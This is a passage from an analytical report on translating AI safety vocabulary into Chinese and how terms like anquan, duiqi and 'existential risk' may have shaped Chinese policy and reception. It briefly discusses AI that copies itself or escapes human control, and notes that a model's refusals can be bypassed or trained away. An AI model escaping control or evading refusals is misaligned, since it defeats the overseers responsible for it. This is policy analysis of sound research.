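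Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly agreed with Todd but thought professional translators could still usefully prepare a small set of core texts. Wang also saw a problem with relying on personal contact. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had reported that police in China sometimes harassed them, closely monitored their activities and limited those activities to fewer than 20 people. Wang didn't know whether effective altruists would be treated the same way, but these anecdotes are a reason to doubt that private meetings are safer than a published book.

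Another commenter suggested testing a faster approach in Taiwan. But most educated people on the mainland can read Taiwan's traditional characters, so a bad translation might spread there too.

People who had already built groups in other languages disagreed with each other. An organiser familiar with Germany and Switzerland supported Todd. German publishers had brought out introductory books, but much of the more advanced material was only in English, and journalists kept quoting Singer's views on infanticide. A Czech organiser thought that if the local group had waited even longer, it might have lost its core members, who had other things they could do. The Czech organiser also pointed out that neither case is much like China.

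By 2022 people were arguing separately for translating work on AI. In an online discussion that August, one participant argued that course material on alignment was a much higher priority than general introductions to effective altruism. A student who started from the general material would have to accept the movement's ideas, conclude that alignment was important, and then look for a way to work on it, with few, if any, structured courses available in Chinese. The participant also thought the movement's ethics was unnecessary, because people only need to understand why AI might be extremely dangerous and why very capable systems might arrive soon.

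A text on alignment needn't mention the movement at all, so it avoids Todd's complaints about youxiao lita zhuyi. Lock-in is still a risk, because the first Chinese words for technical ideas could stick too. How much harm a delay would do also depends on who the readers are. Wang expected the first groups to be students at elite universities and urban professionals, who would have no problem with English. The case for translating quickly is stronger for other readers.

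Todd had already become more favourable to expansion by January 2022, when he wrote that he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures and that expanding into new languages now seemed a higher priority. He still thought his original arguments were important for China, and still wanted a team of native speakers to build a community there before anyone invested heavily. He gave the Tianxia Fellowship in China as a good example. Tianxia (天下), "all under heaven", is a classical expression for the world.

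Seven months later, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, advertised for bilingual people to translate web content on AI safety, catastrophic risks and effective altruism, according to a list of posts that link to Todd's post.

### Translated books and their titles

Todd's advice could only influence people who listened to him, and Chinese publishers had no reason to wait for effective altruists to agree on the right words. A commenter in *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible*, a 2020 LessWrong forum discussion, explained that books are generally translated because a local publisher thinks a translation is worthwhile, buys the rights and hires a translator.

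A forum post by gpcn reports that the movement's growing network of people working on China and global priorities also supported the Chinese translations of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The post still advises against broad outreach. Supporting these translations is consistent with that advice because Todd had recommended books over short articles for explaining complicated ideas.

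The Chinese title of *Human Compatible* is *AI xinsheng* (AI新生). *Xinsheng* means "new life" or "rebirth", and people use it for a fresh start after prison or a serious illness. It can also mean "new student". Someone who sees only the title might expect a cheerful book about AI's next generation.

The English title adapts a term from computing, where a compatible device works with the rest of your equipment. Chinese has a direct equivalent, jianrong (兼容), but the Chinese title doesn't use it. The titles in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) show that this omission isn't due to a peculiarity of the Chinese language.

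| Language | Title in English translation | "Compatible"? | "Control"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | AI: New Life | No | No |
| Japanese | AI: New Life | No | No |
| Korean | How to Make AI That Coexists with Humans | Roughly | No |
| Turkish | AI for Humanity: AI and the Problem of Control | No | Yes |
| Ukrainian | Compatible with Humans: AI and the Problem of Control | Yes | Yes |

The Japanese title uses the same characters as the Chinese one. One publisher may have copied the other, but the list doesn't include a reason for the choice. Only the Turkish and Ukrainian titles keep "the problem of control", the phrase in Russell's English subtitle that best shows the book contains a warning.

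"New life" does suit Russell's solution, which is to rebuild AI so that machines remain unsure what people want and keep learning it from them. But only readers who already knew the argument would see this. Even so, two Chinese specialists, the computer scientist Huang Tiejun and the chairperson of the Beijing Academy of AI, endorsed the translation in 2021.

*The Precipice* became *Weiya* (危崖), "perilous cliff". Wei is also the first character of weixian (危险), "danger", so the Chinese title is slightly more explicit than the English one. It is also more literary, since the everyday word for a cliff is xuanya (悬崖). That word appears in an idiom about reining in a horse at the edge, which is close to what Ord wants humanity to do. Someone browsing can't tell from "precipice" or weiya alone what might fall, but English readers can learn this from the subtitle, *Existential Risk and the Future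 of Humanity*.

The Chinese title of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, *Renji duiqi*, omits the word "problem". Duiqi normally implies success, so the title could mean that humans and machines are already aligned. Renji, "human-machine", also appears in renji gongcheng (人机工程), "ergonomics", so someone browsing might expect advice on designing screens and chairs. Adding wenti (问题), "problem", would have prevented both misunderstandings.

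Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is easier to translate, because chaoji zhineng (超级智能), "super intelligence", is an established term with much the same meaning. But neither the English word nor chaoji, which is also the "super" in "supermarket", sounds like a warning. The warning is in the subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so a reader who hears only the main title in either language could expect a book in praise of intelligent machines.

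### The organisation that began translating

In *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, Todd and Tse (2018) called for more specialists on China who could advise Western organisations and help them work with Chinese ones.

Brian Tse, Todd's co-author, later founded Concordia AI. *Kwan Yee Ng*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of a Concordia AI manager, describes the organization as a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Concordia AI's Chinese name begins with anyuan (安远), which combines the an of anquan with yuan ("far"), and does not include zhuyi.

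In 2022 Concordia completed what one of its analysts called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Brian Christian and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Concordia translated some works on alignment into Chinese to publicise the lectures. Other people had already translated the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research.

Concordia's approach fits advice from both sides of the earlier argument. It is a Chinese organisation whose staff know the subject, as Todd wanted, and it translated technical material without first teaching readers about effective altruism. Its choices show that the two pieces of advice were easier to combine than the debate suggested, though one organisation's example doesn't prove either side right.

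Concordia AI also explains Chinese work to foreigners. Its English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, says the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's report on AI safety in China came out in July. Concordia AI describes Chinese testing as paying more attention to power-seeking AI and chemical or biological misuse, "rather than just toxicity, bias, and content security". "Content security" is presumably neirong anquan (内容安全), the kind of anquan that concerns what a chatbot is allowed to say.

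### Translations that leave out China

Chinese media also translate Western writing on AI risk without being asked, and often leave parts out. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analyses more than 60 mainland sources that covered four American essays. All four essays discuss US-China competition, but only 43% of the sources mention it.

The financial news provider Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) published an almost complete Chinese translation of "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The translation omitted the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat, but kept the general discussion of how authoritarian governments could misuse AI. Another translation, by a headhunting firm, replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". AI Era, a popular account on the messaging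 service WeChat, published a timeline from another essay, "AI 2027", without any of the events involving China.

AI Frontiers attributes most of these cuts to individual writers and editors. The original essays are freely accessible in China, and some Chinese sources discuss the sensitive passages openly, which would be surprising if officials had ordered everyone to remove them. Some editors may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than about geopolitics.

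This is some evidence that Todd and his colleagues overestimated the danger of censorship, at least for essays about AI. But the analysis could only include articles that its author could find, so any more complete translation that officials quickly deleted would probably be missing.

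## Did the translations change how safety ideas were received in China?

Chinese editors who cut the paragraphs about China from American essays changed what their readers learned about AI risk. Translators may have done the same less visibly by their choice of words. There are four hypotheses about how:

1. Anquan is so broad that worries about catastrophe could enter a policy category that officials already accepted.
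2. The same breadth let officials absorb those worries into political security and control of content.
3. Duiqi made alignment acceptable as engineering but detached it from human extinction.
4. "Existential risk" sounded foreign or self-interested and met more resistance than the other terms.

The first two hypotheses could both be true of different offices or different years. Official attitudes to AI changed a great deal between 2019 and 2024, but the word anquan was just as broad in both years. The hypotheses about anquan therefore can't explain why the change came when it did, though they may explain the form it took.

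### Anquan as a way into policy

The main evidence for the first hypothesis is in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), an article for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. For years, Sheehan writes, Chinese leaders said they wanted AI to be anquan, reliable and controllable. The context suggested they meant national security and China's own control over the technology, rather than people's ability to control a machine.

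In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of Party leaders that sets economic and social policy about every five years, called for a system to supervise AI anquan. The Party's English version translates the term as "safety". The plenum's decision doesn't define it, so Sheehan interprets it from context. The clause is in the section on national security, in a part about public safety and disaster relief. It comes after measures on food, medicines and biological hazards, and directly after one on cybersecurity. A separate section covers AI-generated content. He concludes that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, like industrial disasters or epidemics.

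Official commentary in the following weeks was less clear. One explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, came closer to Western worries by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

This partly supports the first hypothesis, because the drafters could add AI to a list of anquan subjects without inventing a category for it. But food, medicines and biological hazards are mostly matters of safety, so a word that meant only "safety" would have fitted the list just as well. The breadth of anquan may still have helped by making it natural to put public safety in a section on national security, where it gets more attention.

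Worries about control had also appeared in official documents earlier, without relying on the word anquan. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry included keeping AI "always under human control" in a list of ethical norms. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same phrase in October 2023. The Party also has its own reason to care, since an AI system beyond human control would, as Sheehan and Singer point out, be beyond the Party's control too. If anquan had a narrower meaning, leaders with that worry would probably have put it under another heading.

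### The company commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed the Rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo (人工智能安全承诺), or "AI anquan commitments". The English version uses two words, "safety and security", for anquan. Researchers have since disagreed about what the companies promised, and their disagreement is relevant to both hypotheses about anquan.

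*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the pledge with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies had made in Seoul seven months earlier. Both include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, openness about what models can do, and staff structures to keep them secure. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He sees a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in the two countries.

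Singer also found differences. The Chinese companies promised more on protecting data and infrastructure, and added a line about open-source models. But their pledge lacks the main feature of the Seoul text, a commitment to decide in advance which risks are unacceptable and what to do if a model reaches that point. He suggests that such red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to boost the economy.

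Alex Colville of the China Media Project calls the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence". He interprets it in light of the generative AI standard, which puts violations of core socialist values first among its risks. TC260 had been preparing the standard since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed, and 10 of the 17 had contributed to it. The standard also requires red-teaming, but with a question bank that covers political content. Colville concludes that the companies probably understood "AI safety and security" as a Party-led project that puts political security first. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, but when Colville asked its chatbot about democratisation in Taiwan, it replied that there was no such process.

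Singer's comparison shows where the text came from and what the companies promised, but not what they did afterwards. Colville's evidence shows what a company must do before launching a chatbot in China, and that most of the signatories helped with those rules. It doesn't show what the signatories meant by the pledge, because a company can run political tests for the internet regulator and weapons tests for other reasons.

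The pledge also came from a different part of the government than Colville's standard. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) announced the pledge, and the AI Industry Alliance led the work on it. Both bodies answer to the industry ministry, while the standard belongs to the internet regulator, the CAC. This makes it riskier to use one text to interpret the other.

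However, a precedent that Singer mentions supports Colville's view. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance produced recommendations and a pledge that later formed the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer thinks this suggests the new pledge could also lead to regulation. But according to Sheehan, the earlier rules were mainly about what AI put online. If the new pledge develops the same way, it may also lead to content control.

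Sheehan and Colville disagree less than they seem to. In an interview for Colville's *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), Sheehan said that when the Party spoke of AI anquan in the past, it mostly meant ideology, political stability and content. He claims only that the term has recently gained a second meaning, closer to the Western one. Colville replies that the first meaning still has priority. Published results of the tests each company runs would show much better than either text how seriously the company takes the second meaning.

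### Chemical weapons as forbidden content

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains better evidence for the second hypothesis. For the study, researchers fluent in Chinese and English read 44 government and company documents in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed, then judged how far the two countries agreed.

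| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Users lack information about a system; systems are unreliable |
| Moderate | Systems fail in unusual conditions; bias; nobody can explain a system's decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

"Dangerous capabilities", the category closest to catastrophic risk, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion, and AI that acts autonomously or copies itself. Documents from both countries mentioned chemical and biological weapons, though American ones did so more often. Chinese concern about AI copying itself or escaping human control was much rarer.

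China and the US differed more in how they classified these dangers. CAICT tested models on hazardous chemicals, but listed them under "content security", in a subcategory for lawbreaking that also covered gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI instead called for assessing how much more an AI system would help someone make a weapon than the internet already does.

The two headings can lead to different tests. A model that refuses to answer questions about hazardous chemicals passes if they are treated as a content problem. It may still fail if they are treated as a capability problem, because a user may find a way around the refusal or, with an open model, train it away. Of the effects that might be attributed to the breadth of anquan, this one has the clearest practical consequences.

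The word anquan may still not be the cause. "Content security" presumably translates neirong anquan, which already specifies the kind of anquan, so the vagueness of anquan didn't lead CAICT to this category. A chatbot's answer is also content in any language. CAICT later renamed the category after "bottom lines" or "red lines" without needing a new word for safety.

TC260 has been inconsistent as well. Siddiqui and colleagues report that in 2024 it mentioned chemical and biological weapons in its safety requirements for generative AI, then removed the reference in a later draft. In 2025 it featured these weapons prominently in version 2.0 of its governance framework. The vocabulary was the same throughout, so it can't explain these decisions. One likely reason is that the framework isn't binding, which makes it easier to add risks that nobody yet knows how to test for.

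Tools built for content control can also be used for other kinds of safety. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes how Chinese regulators first built a system of registration and testing to control information online, then used it for companion chatbots, and have begun to apply it to AI agents.

Because anquan covers both safety and security, opponents of caution have a convenient reply. According to Sheehan's 2024 article, Chinese policy advisers often quote a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which is presumably also anquan in the Chinese. Opponents can therefore answer a call for slower development in the name of anquan by saying that slowness is itself the greatest threat to anquan. American politicians make much the same argument about losing the AI race, but they usually have to switch from "safety"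 to "national security".

### Alignment as engineering

Chinese researchers clearly accept alignment as engineering, which is the first half of the third hypothesis. Groups at leading universities publish technical papers on it, often building on Western work. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has promoted a three-level plan for safe AGI, which *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes in detail. The plan places alignment at the lowest level, as a basic technique for getting a model roughly right. This level, called "approximate alignment", includes training a model further on examples of good answers. At the higher levels, developers can intervene in the system, and the system can reflect on its own values.

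But the same plan is about AGI, which counts against the second half. Zhou argues that safety should improve as fast as capability, which he calls the "45° law" after the angle of the line on a graph. A 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and others proposes alignment and control as remedies for the dangers of AGI, including an intelligence explosion. Its English title calls these dangers "security risks", so the researchers presumably described superhuman AI as an anquan problem three years before the Third Plenum.

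Some Chinese authors discuss duiqi without mentioning extinction, as in the management review of value alignment, but English-language writing for companies also treats alignment as making chatbots polite, lawful and useful. ChatGPT probably reinforced this meaning in both languages, because every company that wanted a competing product had to learn how to train a model on human feedback. After that, alignment would have looked like ordinary engineering under any Chinese name.

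A fair test would compare articles on alignment in both languages within the same fields, such as law, computing and business, and measure what share mention loss of control or extinction. If that share were much lower for the Chinese articles in every field, the third hypothesis would be more plausible.

### Resistance to "existential risk"

The strongest support for the fourth hypothesis comes from Dong, who worked on the Chinese glossary of AI terms. She begins her 2025 article by asking why, if AI threatens everyone's survival, countries sign declarations about it and then go back to competing.

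She answers that they are also competing to define the risk. Nuclear weapons have measurable effects, such as blast and radiation, but nobody can yet prove whether the worst danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover. Whoever gets their definition accepted can therefore influence regulations and markets. She argues that the American vocabulary of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

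Dong applies the same reasoning to everyone else. European talk of "ethics" and "trustworthy AI" suits a region with experience in regulating data, and China's slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. She says OpenAI emphasises alignment partly because the company is good at it. She also says that research and safeguards are essential however people define the risks, and doesn't claim that the dangers are imaginary.

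Dong argues that "existential risk" serves American interests, not that it sounds foreign. She wrote in English for *China Daily*, a state newspaper, and doesn't discuss how to translate the term. Her objection would apply equally to shengcun fengxian, miejue fengxian or any other translation. It may also be getting weaker, because Chinese companies now build some of the most capable models, so "frontier models" draws attention to them too. Two days after her article appeared, TC260 released the framework that warns of threats to humanity's survival.

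Many senior Chinese scientists seem unembarrassed to talk about such threats. According to MIRI, Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. He and Huang Tiejun also signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. But Zeng gave his UN speech to diplomats, so it shows little about what Chinese audiences accept.

The statements collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* are more useful, because most come from Chinese-language sources and many from events in China with no foreign audience. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI becomes conscious. He also said in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks, even though the networks were still primitive. Huang expects machines to be able to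 do anything humans can by about 2045, and has wondered what would then be left for people to do.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, went further in a Chinese-language commentary on version 2.0 of the framework. In Sheehan and Singer's translation, he said one of the most important updates was that "existential risks" had entered policy considerations, and gave weapons of mass destruction and AI that becomes uncontrollable as examples. Whichever Chinese term he used, he evidently didn't think it would put off readers of an official document.

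Speeches like these show that prominent people can raise the subject in public, but not that their listeners agree. Some speakers may want to appear far-sighted, and Zhang Bo is chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems. People who found the idea foreign or alarmist may also have ignored it, which would leave little evidence of their views.

Any resistance among the public could have causes unrelated to translation. openDemocracy traces Chinese optimism about AI partly to memories of the "century of humiliation", when foreign powers dominated the country. People who fear falling behind again are unlikely to welcome a warning to slow down, however it is translated. An experiment could separate these causes by giving Chinese readers a short warning and varying both its terms and the author's stated nationality, American or Chinese. If the nationality affected their reactions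 and the terms didn't, the fourth hypothesis would be right that readers are suspicious but wrong to attribute this to the word.

### What keyword searches miss

Translation also affects how researchers measure Chinese opinion. Wasil and Durgin added 生存风险 (shengcun fengxian) and 对齐 (duiqi) to the usual term for AGI when they searched for Chinese statements. They also read material that the two added terms would not have found, but anyone who relied on those terms would miss many statements.

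| Text or speaker | Wording | Would 生存风险 or 对齐 find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun's 2015 article on machines that surpass people | "Super brain" | Probably not |
| Zhang Bo on losing control of machines more intelligent than people | "Intelligent robots", "subjective consciousness" | Probably not |
| Fortune China's report on the 2023 extinction statement | 灭绝风险 (miejue fengxian) | Probably not |
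| The scientists' statement of October 2023 | 生存性风险 (shengcunxing fengxian) | Not with the first term, perhaps with the second |
| The Third Plenum's decision | AI anquan | Probably not |

The scientists' term in the fourth row, 生存性风险, means the same as 生存风险, but an exact search for 生存风险 misses it because of the extra character 性.

The same keywords also return irrelevant texts. Searches for duiqi return papers on machine translation and page layout instructions, and searches for shengcun fengxian return texts about companies that are short of money. A simple count of results could therefore miss relevant texts while including irrelevant ones.

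A less obvious problem is that these search terms translate Western ones, so they are most likely to find authors who know the Western literature and sound like their Western colleagues. Someone with a different theory of what could go wrong would probably have used different words. Wasil and Durgin concluded that experts in the two countries seem to share an understanding of some concrete dangers. That may well be true, but their method would favour this result, especially because they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks.

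Siddiqui and colleagues avoided this problem by reading whole documents, but they still had to sort the passages into categories, which they adapted from a US list compiled at Georgetown University. The list treats unreliable systems and weak cybersecurity as separate risks, so the researchers had to decide which one a Chinese text meant even when it said only anquan. Two of them rated each case of overlap independently and discussed any disagreements, but the team didn't measure how consistently different readers sorted the passages.

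Their selection of documents matters too. They used 30 from China and 14 from the United States, and much of the American material came from Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since cancelled. The researchers also left out international declarations and think-tank reports, where Chinese experts often discuss catastrophe most openly.

Even so, their result contrasts with Guo and Zhang's word counts, which seemed to show the governments far apart. Siddiqui and colleagues read for meaning and found at least moderate agreement on every type of risk except privacy. The two studies used different documents, so the methods may not explain the whole difference. But counting words tends to make two countries look further apart than they are if they describe the same danger in different words.

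### Other explanations for the change

Chinese concern about AI risk grew fastest after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Sheehan describes extreme risks as marginal in Chinese policy debates before then. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of AI held a full day of talks on the safety of advanced systems, with leading Chinese and Western scientists. The earliest dated uses of duiqi for AI are also from 2023. ChatGPT probably caused both the concern and the use of the word to spread, so it is hard to show that one led to the other.

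Personal contacts also mattered. Andrew Yao spent thirty years at American universities before returning to China, and in 2023 he co-wrote a paper on extreme risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Zhou worked for IBM in the United States for over a decade, and he introduced his 45° law soon after METR, an American group that tests AI systems, published a similar graph. Academics have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States, so a few well-connected scientists could have had a large effect. These scientists could also read the original work in English. If the ideas first reached China mainly through them, translations had little to do with it and mattered mostly to the officials, journalists and students who heard about the ideas later.

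The state's priorities explain some of the timing. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese policy moves back and forth between control and growth, depending on how leaders see the economy and China's technological position. When leaders think China is behind, they are less willing to burden companies with rules.

The translations' effect on research funding is harder to judge. Huang at the Beijing Academy of AI and Zhou at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have both warned in Chinese about advanced AI, and both laboratories have state backing. Zhou's laboratory does some of the country's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities, while Huang's has produced little safety research. The two men share a language, so the difference must come from money, staff or priorities.

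Unemployment is a good comparison because the Chinese word for it, shiye (失业), is an everyday word that poses no translation problem. Yet Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fears of AI replacing workers have risen sharply only in the past two years, among both ordinary people and policy specialists. TC260's first framework mentioned the subject briefly and vaguely, and the second discussed it at more length. If concern can stay low for years and then rise quickly when the word is already familiar, a similar rise in concern about loss of control doesn't need a linguistic explanation either.

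Rivalry with the United States gave China a reason to sign the declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, since officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, but it also made them suspicious of American proposals. When the two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the US to lift its export controls. A better translation of "existential risk" would not have helped, because the delegations had come to talk about different things.

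### If translators had chosen other words

If Chinese had always used anbao for security and anquan only for safety, the CAC would still regulate the internet and want chatbots to avoid forbidden political content. Its drafters would have had to decide which word suited that aim and might have disagreed, as the people who translated the generative AI standard into English did. The Third Plenum could still have listed AI after food and medicines.

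If Chinese had separate words for safety and security, foreign readers might have noticed the biggest difference. Singer and Colville would have known which one the 17 companies had signed up to, and analysts would not have to write "safety/security" when the context is ambiguous.

A different word for alignment would probably have changed even less. Companies would have trained their chatbots the same way if they had called alignment "calibration". A different translation of existential risk could have had a larger effect on general readers. They would have understood immediately from *miejue fengxian* ("extinction risk") that the subject was human extinction, although the term is narrower than Bostrom's.

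Recent talks between the U.S. and Chinese governments come close to testing how much a name matters. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. By then the Brookings and CISS teams had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks and each side had published three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In September the two governments announced the details but gave the dialogue different names, as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised a channel for "AI incidents".

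The American name reflects Trump's dislike of the term "AI" and his use of "super intelligence" for the whole technology. Someone who searched US documents for the phrase could easily mistake this for a sudden fear of superintelligence. The Russian state outlet Sputnik came close to that mistake in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), where it added "superintelligence" in brackets to explain "SI" in a quotation from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

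The governments agreed despite using different names for their AI dialogue. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun kept calling it an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The article also says that Bessent suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

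Definitions will matter more once the US-China AI incident channel is in use. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said the governments would have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to report. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. If the governments also decide to report any "loss of control", they will first have to agree on which of the two glossaries' definitions to use.
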